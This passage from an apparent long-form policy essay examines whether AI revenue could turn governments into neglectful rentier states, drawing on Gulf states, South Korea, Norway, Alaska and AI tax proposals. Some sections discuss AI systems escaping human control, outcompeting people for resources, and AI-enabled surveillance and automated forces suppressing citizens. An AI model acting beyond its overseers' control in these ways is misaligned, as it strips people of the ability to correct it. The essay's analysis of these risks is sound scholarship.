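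The middle class mattered partly because, with its members protesting, the government could no longer dismiss the protesters as radicals. Economic growth had created this class, as Huntington's theory predicts. But his other explanation, that authoritarian governments fall because they stop performing, doesn't fit a year when the economy grew by about 12 percent.

Roh gave way in June 1987 mainly because of protests, and strikes played a smaller part than people often assume. Labor disputes rose from 276 in 1986 to 3,749 in 1987, but most of the 1987 disputes took place between July and September, after he had made his political promise. Workers used the new freedom to organize unions, and their economic leverage helped turn the promise into large pay raises.

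South Korea's dependence on its citizens' work had not been enough to protect them earlier. In May 1980 troops crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju and killed well over a hundred people, and the economy soon recovered. Chun considered sending in the army again in June 1987. This time the protests were nationwide, the American government warned against using troops, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the next year. All three made a crackdown riskier, but the protesters controlled only the scale of the protests.

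Roh also had less to lose than most dictators. The two main opposition leaders both ran for president in December and together won about 55 percent of the vote, but Roh won with 36.6 percent. If rulers refuse to share power when they expect to lose everything, as Paine's theory implies, a divided opposition may have made democracy easier to concede.

That concession still had force 37 years later. In December 2024, seven months after Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Crowds gathered outside the building, and 190 of the 300 members got past soldiers and police and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply, and he did within hours. The assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in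 April 2025.

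## The argument that AI revenue would make states rentier

Unlike South Korea's military rulers, Kuwait's emir mostly does not depend on his citizens' work for revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could put nearly every government in the emir's position. AGI here means AI that can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person.

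### How the intelligence curse would work

Drago and Laine begin with the reasons powerful institutions have for treating people well. Citizens pay taxes, and they can vote a government out or threaten it with revolt. A state funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so good schools, roads and courts partly pay for themselves. Employers have similar reasons. Silicon Valley companies have given programmers free meals and done their laundry to keep rivals from hiring them.

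AGI would remove the economic reason. Drago imagines a company in 2030 that can replace a junior analyst with a faster and better AI system for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. The company stops hiring analysts and then dismisses most of those it has, because competitors that did so first could undercut it. Once enough companies do the same, wages are a small part of national income, and most of the money goes to companies that develop or use AI. The government then relies less on income tax and more on taxes from those companies.

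At that point, educating people would stop paying for itself. Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 per student and raises the student's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $15,000, a net gain of $5,000. If AI cuts that increase in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back only $3,000 and loses $7,000. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still want human teachers, but they think the state would have no incentive to fund the schools.

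They expect AI to affect governments more strongly than oil has. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, but the owners of AI would never need to prepare for life without it. Oil states also need people to run ministries and armies, and AI might do that work too. Competing governments might also fear that spending money on citizens would leave them behind in AI.

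If AI replaces most workers, the shift in tax revenue follows almost automatically, but cuts in public spending do not. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who will never repay the money through their work, because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Drago and Laine's prediction therefore requires votes and sympathy to lose their influence on public spending as people lose their wages.

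### Losing influence while getting richer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about tax revenue within a broader account of how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, but also because institutions can't function without them. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI produces much of a country's output, it will also generate much of the tax revenue, and the government will have less reason to develop human skills. The paper cites rentier states as an existing example of governments that depend less on their citizens.

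Drago and Laine expect mass poverty unless governments change course. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment". In it, people keep a good deal of wealth through shares or government payments but have less say in economic and political decisions. The economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, although politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to write and carry out the laws. This is comfortable powerlessness, and it would count as a success if measured by GDP per person.

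On this argument, redistribution would not solve the problem, because it would make people depend on the state. Someone who pays $10,000 a year in tax can withhold some of it by working less. If they instead received $10,000 a year from the government, the government would have economic leverage over them because it could stop the payments. The widows and housewives in Kuwait who lost their allowances along with their citizenship were in roughly this position.

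Kulveit and colleagues also say that people become less politically engaged when they pay no tax. The experiments only partly support this, since people in Ghana and Uganda cared as much about oil and aid money as about taxes. If that carries over to AI revenue, people might keep making demands after they stopped paying tax, but the government could ignore them more easily.

### What could happen to labor's share of income

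Both arguments assume that wages will make up a much smaller share of national income. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a draft chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows how that could happen even if wages do not fall.

In his model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and the supply of computing power, or compute, keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while fine dining and the performing arts are probably accessory. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people can still help with it, and people may keep some accessory work because automating it would waste compute. In simplified form, output is then:

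Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the available compute, H is the compute that human work saves, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). Since H stays fixed while Q grows, that share falls towards zero. The table uses invented numbers, with A = 1 and H = 100.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor's share | Output lost if half of workers stop |
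|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Workers earn the same amount in every row, but a strike that would cause a severe recession in the first row's economy would hardly matter in the last row's. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working in an economy like the last one, no one would notice.

He also argues that total wages would be higher than they were before AGI. If workers could earn more in a zone without AI, producing as they did before, a competitive economy would move them there. The AI economy must therefore pay them at least as much in total. Individual workers can still lose, and total wages may drop suddenly during the transition. The argument fails if AI uses up a finite resource that people need for their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which AI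 systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

Restrepo's results therefore give more support to the prediction that workers will lose leverage than to the prediction that they will be unable to earn a living. They don't show when either would happen. He cites an estimate of about 10²¹ calculations per second for all the world's computers, and puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, labor would keep almost 90 percent of income even after a thousandfold increase in compute. However, the estimate of the world's computing capacity dates from 2023, and AI may do many jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.

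A government could not make up for labor's falling share by taxing wages more heavily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, give a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labor:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP. When capital's share rises to 90 percent, the maximum drops to 9.5 percent, and at 99 percent it is about 1 percent. To keep its present budget, a government would then have to find most of the money elsewhere.

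### Whether AI is enough like oil

Critics of *The Intelligence Curse* object that an AI model is not much like an oil deposit. Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, and its owner knows roughly what it is worth. An AI developer has rivals trying to build something better or cheaper, so it has to keep investing in new models. If it earns 100 and spends 95 on running its current model and building the next one, only 5 is left for its owners and the tax authorities. By comparison, most of the price of a cheaply pumped barrel of oil is rent.

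Another critic suggested that AGI might pursue its own goals instead of serving as anyone's resource. Drago replied that AGI doesn't have to behave like a resource, as long as it creates incentives like those of the resource curse. His reply also partly answers the objection about competition. In Restrepo's model, markets are perfectly competitive, yet labor's share of income still falls to zero because income goes to the owners of compute. Competition among developers might also shift profits to the owners of chips, land and power plants, but workers lose leverage in either case.

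But a government needs revenue to become a rentier state, and competition could leave it with very little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulation of the British economy, finds that ordinary corporate tax would miss almost all the income from AI, because British companies would deduct the license fees they pay to the AI's owners from their taxable profits. For example, a company with sales of 100 might pay a foreign developer 90 and spend 10 on other costs, leaving no profit to tax. More competition among developers would lower the fee and help customers, but it would also shrink the rent that Britain might tax.

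A country without its own AI developers could therefore lose its income tax revenue and gain no rent to replace it. Its government might want to provide for people but be unable to afford it. In that respect, it would be more like a poor country that depends on aid than like Kuwait.

Governments also don't own the leading AI companies, whereas most oil states control their oil. Beblawi's definition of a rentier state requires the government to be the main recipient of the rent. This condition seems to have mattered, since Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalizations of the 1970s. If AI companies remain private and pay little tax, they will hold much of the power that comes with the money. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become rentiers themselves, but the history of oil states provides much less evidence about how private companies would treat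 a population they did not need.

### Norway, Congo and other comparisons

Drago and Laine contrast Norway, whose citizens share in its oil wealth, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They attribute Norway's success to its strong institutions. A critic responded that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that institutions were the cause.

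The figures in *The Intelligence Curse* support the critic. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in Congo, so dependence on resources cannot explain why their citizens live so differently. Drago and Laine also mention Congo's more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, which its government cannot spend while they are still in the ground. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison because they had similar rents per person, and they too had very different results.

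Drago has also defended the argument by pointing to nineteenth-century South America. Exports of guano, a fertilizer made of bird droppings, allowed Peru to abolish a tax in 1855 and to put off modernizing its tax system. By 1900, nitrate and iodine accounted for half of the Chilean government's revenue but only 14 percent of the country's GDP. The Chilean case suggests that a government could come to depend on AI revenue while most people still had jobs, but it does not show that the government would then neglect them.

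Another objection is that many failed rentier states were poor when they discovered their resources. Their rulers could neglect the public by not building schools, whereas the government of a rich country would have to close schools that people already use. Eibl and Hertog explain the survival of Oman's public services in a similar way. But governments can sometimes withdraw benefits that people rely on, as Saudi Arabia did in its 2020 austerity measures.

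### A mistaken claim about Saudi Arabia and Oman

Irwin and colleagues use rentier states to show what happens when governments do not need their citizens. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

A few very rich people can raise a country's average income while most people remain poor, but they have little effect on average schooling because each person spends only a limited number of years in school. Oman's average schooling and low child mortality would hardly have been possible if most families were destitute, and Saudi Arabia ranks even higher on human development. Some Saudis and Omanis are poor, but most are not. The claim that most people are poor is easier to defend for Venezuela, given the hardship there after the oil price fell.

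*The Intelligence Curse* also counts those three countries as rentier states, along with Norway. But Drago and Laine acknowledge that rents sometimes pay for large safety nets, and they describe Oman's progress in detail.

The mistake affects the argument because Irwin and colleagues attribute poverty in resource-rich states mainly to governments' lack of incentive to look after people. The governments of Oman and Saudi Arabia had little need for their citizens' taxes, yet they provided for people while withholding political power. If these countries are the right precedent, people in a post-labor economy might have an income but no political power, and measures of poverty would give little warning of this.

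That outcome may be too optimistic. Eibl and Hertog's evidence suggests that fear of revolt made oil-rich rulers more generous. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would last once AI could help governments detect and suppress opposition. Gulf rulers also had small citizen populations to provide for, and most did not have to choose between paying citizens and keeping up in a technological race.

### Being able to pay

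If AI raises a country's output to $180,000 per person and the government captures a fifth of it, the government has $36,000 a year for each person. That is about Oman's entire income per person today, and more than four times the rent per person that Oman and Equatorial Guinea received between 1995 and 2014.

The government could give everyone $30,000 and run the state on the other $6,000. It could also give everyone $5,000, or nothing, and spend the rest on data centers, weapons and palaces. GDP per person could be $180,000 in all three cases. Equatorial Guinea's government could have afforded far better health care than it provided, so a larger budget would not by itself have helped its people. A self-interested ruler who doesn't have to fear a revolt or a strike pays his people nothing, whether he has $8,000 per person or $36,000.

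Generosity takes a smaller share of a larger budget. A $5,000 payment would use 63 percent of a budget of $8,000 per person but only 14 percent of a budget of $36,000 per person. Some critics of *The Intelligence Curse* therefore think that ordinary people could do fairly well if even a few powerful people cared about them a little. One critic compares these benefactors to vegans, who go to some trouble for animals that can't do anything for them in return. The comparison is not very reassuring, because most people who could afford to stop eating meat have not done so.

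Rivalry between states could also reduce what citizens receive. A government that gives each person $10,000 has $26,000 per person left to spend on AI and everything else, while a rival that gives nothing has $36,000. If that difference decided which of them won a war, even a well-meaning ruler might cut the payments. How much this matters depends on whether the rivalry is that severe, which the revenue figures don't show.

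The assumption that the state captures a fifth of output may also be too high. Corporate income tax raised an average of 3.5 percent of GDP across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). At that rate, output of $180,000 per person would yield $6,300 each in tax. If profits replaced wages, raising capital's share of income from 40 to 100 percent, and the tax grew in proportion, it would still yield less than $16,000 per person.

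### Current tax revenue

Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the OECD average. This is a useful warning sign that a state depends on rents, but it doesn't show that the state neglects its citizens, because Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse.

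Rich countries show no such shift so far. *The Intelligence Curse* puts corporate taxes at 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts them at 11.9 percent in 2023. The OECD reports that the share fell between those two years, so the 2023 figure is probably higher because the two figures come from different editions of the data. Over the same period, the share from personal income tax increased, and the share from social security contributions, which mostly come out of wages, rose by 0.7 percentage points.

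Taxes on labor grew again in 2024. According to the OECD (2025), social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and personal income tax revenue increased in 28, partly because governments raised effective tax rates on labor to pay for their spending. They were relying more on people's work, the opposite of what the intelligence curse would produce.

Across a wider group of 135 jurisdictions, corporate taxes rose from 12.3 percent of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). But this comparison starts more than two decades before today's AI systems, and part of the change came from low-income countries, where corporate tax grew from 0.8 to 3.1 percent of GDP. Large multinational companies' share of corporate tax rose from 42.8 percent in 2017 to 44.5 percent in 2023 in the 60 jurisdictions covered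 by the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026).

The United States might show a shift early because many leading AI companies are American. The next table shows the sources of federal revenue from October to April in two successive fiscal years, calculated from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

| Source | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
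| Individual income taxes | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| Payroll taxes | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| Corporate income taxes | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Customs duties | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Other | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The corporate share fell by more than a quarter, while new tariffs tripled the share from customs duties. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, through June, corporate tax revenue was $86 billion, or 24 percent, lower than a year earlier (The Fiscal Times, *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). It had also fallen by 15 percent in fiscal 2025, which the Congressional Budget Office attributed partly to President Trump's tax and spending law (The Fiscal Times, 2025).

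Income could be shifting towards AI companies even if corporate tax revenue is falling. Companies can deduct much of the cost of building data centers, so an investment boom may reduce their tax bills for years before the profits arrive. Shareholders who sell stock at a gain pay individual income tax, so some income from AI appears in the same line of the table as income from wages.

Labor's share of national income would be a clearer sign. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. They also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital. This would help show whether AI had begun to replace wages, even if tax law kept the change out of the revenue figures.

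## What leverage citizens would keep, and which institutions protect it

A government can lose more than taxes on wages when its citizens stop cooperating. People can also strike, refuse to fight, obstruct official business, vote against the government, leave the country or live off their own property. Citizens of the rich Gulf states already lack much of this leverage, and AI could weaken what remains.

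### Taxes and strikes

No Gulf monarchy collects a personal income tax yet, and foreigners do most of the work in the private sector. In Kuwait, more than four in five employed citizens work for the government, while foreigners fill about 95 percent of private-sector jobs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have a similar division. Saudi Arabia has moved further from it by setting quotas for hiring nationals, and more than two million Saudis now work for private employers. Citizens generally prefer public jobs because they offer better pay, shorter hours and more security. Private employers prefer migrants because they accept lower wages and can't easily leave the sponsor who brought them in.

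Most Gulf citizens would achieve little by striking. If the clerks in a Kuwaiti ministry stopped work for a week, permits would be late but the oil would still flow. Migrants could do far more damage, since they build the houses and staff the hospitals, but a migrant who strikes risks deportation.

Oil workers are an exception because, though few, they can briefly interrupt the rent. Most Saudi employees of the oil company Aramco went on strike in 1953 and won higher pay, but the king banned strikes three years later. In April 2016 thousands of Kuwaiti oil workers walked out over planned pay cuts, and production fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. The government refused to negotiate while they were out, output began to recover, and the union ended the strike after three days. In an AI economy, the people who run power stations and data centers might have similar leverage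 until machines can do their jobs too.

AI companies might gain the power to strike in place of workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, which he considers possible rather than likely, where these companies could cut off a country's access to their systems, with an effect like that of a national strike. A government that had replaced its accountants and clerks with foreign AI would find that threat hard to ignore. Carvalho therefore wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems.

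### Soldiers and officials

Gulf rulers still need people to guard them and carry out their orders, but those people aren't always their own citizens. Bahrain has long recruited foreigners into its security forces. In March 2011, Saudi troops and Emirati police crossed into Bahrain to support its government as it suppressed mass protests. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have relatives among the protesters. But Gulf armies still rely partly on citizens, and Qatar, the Emirates and Kuwait have introduced or restored conscription since 2014.

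Rulers cannot be sure that human soldiers will obey. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Machines that followed the same orders without delay might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

Officials can resist more quietly, by losing a file or leaking a plan. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of warning someone. The chance that nobody talks is then less than 1 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

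The Gulf states are only a partial preview of a post-labor economy. Their rulers can do without most citizens' taxes and private-sector work, but they still need thousands of people to follow orders and many more to accept their rule. A ruler with capable robots and AI officials might need very few people to do either.

### Votes

Gulf citizens can vote in few elections that matter, and they have recently lost some of those. Kuwait's emir suspended the country's parliament, the strongest in the region, in 2024. Qatar held its first national legislative election in 2021, for 30 of the 45 seats in an advisory council. It abolished those elections in 2024, after a referendum in which, by the official count, about 90 percent of voters supported the change.

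AI could remove powerful people's reason to respect election results without directly taking away anyone's vote. Carvalho accepts Bidner and colleagues' argument that elections can help rival elite factions share power, but fears that AI would give a narrow elite around the industry enough common interest to do without elections.

Elections could also continue while voters lose influence to companies. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, argues that the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to control their regulators. It concludes that this pressure, together with AI's effects on jobs, may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies. But it also finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, so it is hard to know how soon workers might lose their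 leverage.

### Leaving and owning

A citizen's threat to leave is effective only if the government would lose something. A government that collects 50 in tax from a worker loses 50 when he emigrates, but a ruler who pays a citizen 20 to prevent a revolt saves 20. Most Gulf citizens are in the second position, and AI could put people elsewhere in it too. The owners of AI companies could still credibly threaten to leave, because they could take taxable profits with them.

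Property can give people an income that does not depend on a job or a ruler's favor. Many Gulf citizens own homes and businesses, but the state controls the oil, and courts offer little protection against a ruler who controls the police. Wealth did not protect the hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen whom the Saudi authorities accused of corruption and detained in November 2017, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. The attorney general later said that settlements had recovered more than $100 billion in property, shares and cash.

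Owning shares in a company also doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those does the same with ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion while owning, directly and indirectly, only about 30 percent of them. A family with a few shares in such a group might receive dividends but would have no say in what the companies did.

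### Whether AI would end the threat of revolt

Citizens with no other leverage might still frighten a ruler by threatening to revolt, as the leftist rebels in Oman did. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this threat. They draw on a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, which describes a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has made so good at monitoring and controlling people that society can no longer restrain it. Drago and Laine think such a state could detect nearly every serious threat to its power and use cheap autonomous drones to defeat any armed uprising it missed. Like the ruler of the invented oil state, a government that no longer feared a revolt could stop paying its citizens.

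There is some evidence that AI already helps governments in this way. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial recognition technology, and that the purchases helped reduce later unrest. But the Chinese authorities still need people to make the arrests. Carvalho's suggestion that AI-generated virtual worlds might distract people from politics is much more speculative.

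Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He focuses on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. They can move easily across borders, and a security service can't frighten them with prison or appeal to their patriotism. He adds that a ruler whose legitimacy depends on economic performance would face a contradiction, because the AI that produced growth would also leave more citizens unemployed and disaffected.

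Most of these problems would weaken a ruler without strengthening his citizens. For example, if an AI system stopped following the king's orders, citizens' pensions would be no safer. Disaffected citizens might gain some influence, but only if the king could not suppress them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will reliably do what rulers want. Drago and Laine's prediction depends on surveillance systems and drones working as ordered. Veitch considers systems that no government can fully control, and he thinks democracies would be no better at holding them to account. Bullock and colleagues allow for both dangers, since they also describe an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses authority to private groups equipped with AI. If AI is useful but somewhat unreliable, a cautious ruler may keep human guards and officials for longer, and citizens would keep some of their current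 leverage.

### Whether votes and taxes are enough

Some critics of the pessimistic view think that citizens don't need economic leverage if they can vote and the state can tax. They point out that shareholders already depend on the law more than on their own strength. The police and courts enforce a factory owner's legal title even if she has never worked there. The law could likewise protect voters who don't work. AI might also strengthen elected governments, because machines built to obey the law would leave generals and officials less room to ignore it.

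This is a good reason to doubt that people without jobs would automatically lose their rights. But enforcing laws at present requires the cooperation of many people. If a president who had lost an election controlled an automated army, voters' legal rights would give them little protection. So those who want to rely on votes have to settle who can give orders to the machines before machines take over much of the work of the army and police. A parliament could, for example, require both a court and the government to approve any domestic use of armed robots.

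Norway and Alaska provide some evidence, since both have elected governments that spend large amounts of oil money on their citizens. But they can't fully test the argument, because most adults there work and the police are human.

### Norway's fund

Norway puts the state's oil revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, a public investment fund. *The Intelligence Curse* puts the fund's value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The finance ministry sets the investment rules and reports to parliament, and the central bank manages the investments, which are all abroad. By law, money can leave the fund only if parliament votes to transfer it to the national budget.

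Under a guideline adopted in 2001, the government should withdraw, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, originally set at 4 percent a year and at 3 percent since 2017. With $300,000 per person in the fund, a 3 percent withdrawal is $9,000 per person. The government can withdraw more in a bad year, as it did during the pandemic.

This money helps pay for hospitals, pensions and everything else in Norway's budget rather than going to Norwegians as individual payments, and no citizen has a legal right to a particular share. A majority in parliament could spend the money faster or cut the services it pays for, but voters could remove that majority within four years, and neither the king nor the government can dissolve parliament early. Kuwait has invested oil money since 1953, longer than Norway has, but its emir could suspend the parliament that oversaw the fund.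 Both countries had large funds and professional managers, so the main difference is who can be removed from office.

Norway was also a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, an advantage other countries can't easily copy. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue has a similar effect, countries would need to strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

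### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from the earnings of its permanent fund. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976. A law sets a formula for the dividend, and residents came to expect the full amount. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget.

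After the oil price collapsed in 2014, Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which reduced the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it did not.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the money that goes into the fund, but not for dividends paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it. The constitution protects the fund's principal for residents collectively, but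 they have no enforceable right to the income.

In 2018, voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, after Walker withdrew shortly before the election. Yet the legislature itself approved less than the old formula required every year from 2017 to 2025, and the 2025 payment was $1,000. It used much more of the fund's earnings to pay for public services, partly because Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax. Residents benefited from that spending, but the smaller dividend took a larger share of income from poorer families. The 2016 cut took about $4,100 from a family of four, which was 10 percent of a $40,000 income and 1 percent of a $410,000 income. An income tax could have raised the same sum mostly from richer people.

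Alaska cut a popular payment even though the people who received it could vote. The state was short of money when it made the first cut, so the case is weak evidence about what a rich government would do. But the process was very different from the Saudi one. The governor published his decision, opponents could sue him without fear of prison, and voters could replace him.

### Taxes on AI

Proposals to share the income from AI usually focus on how to raise the money. For people with little economic leverage, it matters just as much who could stop the payments and who could prevent that.

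Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. Companies often charge by the token. If a customer's usage costs $1 and the tax is 10 percent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final customers' use, so that it does not discourage businesses from using AI. A country without its own AI developers could still collect the tax, because it depends on where customers live, not where the model runs.

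Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check how many tokens an AI company sells, since they already keep records of computer use. If a count was unreliable, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two methods still have unsolved technical problems. A business that ran a model on its own machines could also avoid the cloud companies.

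Foreign governments could also stop a token tax. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against taxes on AI. They suggest that countries act together, since a bloc such as the European Union is harder to intimidate. They also want governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to. This would help because a government has to repeal a tax publicly, but it can fail to introduce one without anyone noticing. Even with the tax in place, parliament would still decide each year whether to give any of the revenue to citizens.

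Korinek and Lockwood (2026) set out a broader two-stage plan in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In the first stage, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, so the government taxes consumption. A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax rate of τ is equivalent to a rate of τ/(1 + τ) on both, so adding 50 percent to prices is like taking a third of people's wages and existing wealth. Rich people without wages would still pay when they spent their money.

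Consumption taxes have a limit, however. Suppose the government gives someone $10,000 and she spends it all on goods that carry a 50 percent tax. The government gets back $3,333, so it has to raise the other two-thirds from people who spend more than they receive. If the owners of AI reinvest nearly everything, there may be too little of that spending to tax.

In the second stage, AI systems or a few owners use most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood then recommend taxing AI capital itself, and compare the problem to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. If capital K would grow to GK in a year, a tax at rate τ pays people τGK and leaves (1 − τ)GK to grow. They assume that people value each year's consumption by its logarithm and multiply the value of each later year by a discount factor β. The best constant rate then maximizes:

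ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] × ln(1 − τ)

A higher payment now raises the first term and lowers the second, because it leaves less capital to pay for later consumption. The best rate is τ = 1 − β, or 4 percent if β is 0.96. The best rate can be higher if people are less willing to wait for growth than the logarithm implies, and Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which it is about 11 percent. The table shows the payments that three tax rates would fund if AI capital starts at 1,000 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

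| Tax rate | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 10 | Payment in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 172 | 706 |
| 11% | 132 | 239 | 461 |
| 40% | 480 | 25 | 1 |

A 4 percent tax pays least at first but most by year 20, while a 40 percent tax uses up the capital. People would have to accept small payments for years and trust that larger ones would follow, which raises the commitment problem again.

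Korinek and Lockwood calculate what a government should do if it wants to maximize human welfare. A ruler with other aims could collect the same tax and keep the money. A tax's effect on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a consumption tax reduces inequality if it pays for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but the effect reverses if the government spends the revenue on capital investment or subsidies for AI.

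In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published comment on the plan, Weinzierl (2025) asks why AI systems beyond human control would "allow" anyone to tax them. If people remain in control, he thinks taxing the owners of capital could be worthwhile even if it slows growth, because it would help others accept the system as legitimate. A government has this reason to keep the tax only if it depends on public acceptance.

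Weinzierl also doubts that a basic income would be enough for people who lose their careers, and suggests subsidizing work, including work people find meaningful but that pays little today. Such work might do more for people's sense of purpose than a check. Politically, though, the subsidized workers would resemble Gulf citizens in public jobs, because the government could stop paying them without losing anything it needed.

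Owners of AI might also avoid taxes by buying and selling less. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and its own purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages to tax. The government could still tax the robots if officials could find them and collect the money.

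### Public ownership of AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for AI companies to pay taxes in shares, so that the public would gradually come to own part of them. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, since they would be worth most if AI replaced a great deal of work and tax revenue from wages collapsed. A national fund could hold the shares and pay everyone a dividend.

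Such a fund would depend less on yearly tax collection, but Alaska's experience suggests that owning the assets does not secure the dividend. A constitution could require the payment and let any citizen sue for it. Those in power could then stop the payments only by amending the constitution or defying the courts, and citizens would notice either. The protection would still depend on the courts and whoever enforced their rulings. A large public fund would also give the government shareholder votes in the most powerful companies, which might make a bad government harder to resist.

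Universal Basic Capital would instead give each person shares. To take them back, a government would have to confiscate millions of accounts, which is harder than cutting a line in the budget. But people can sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of the country's industry ended up with a few rich owners. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also keep people from using their wealth in an emergency.

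A windfall clause relies on companies to keep a promise, made in advance, to share unusually large profits. It gives the public little security if they can renegotiate it as their profits grow. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns and intended anything above the limit to benefit the public through its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained some conditions, but they did not stop it.

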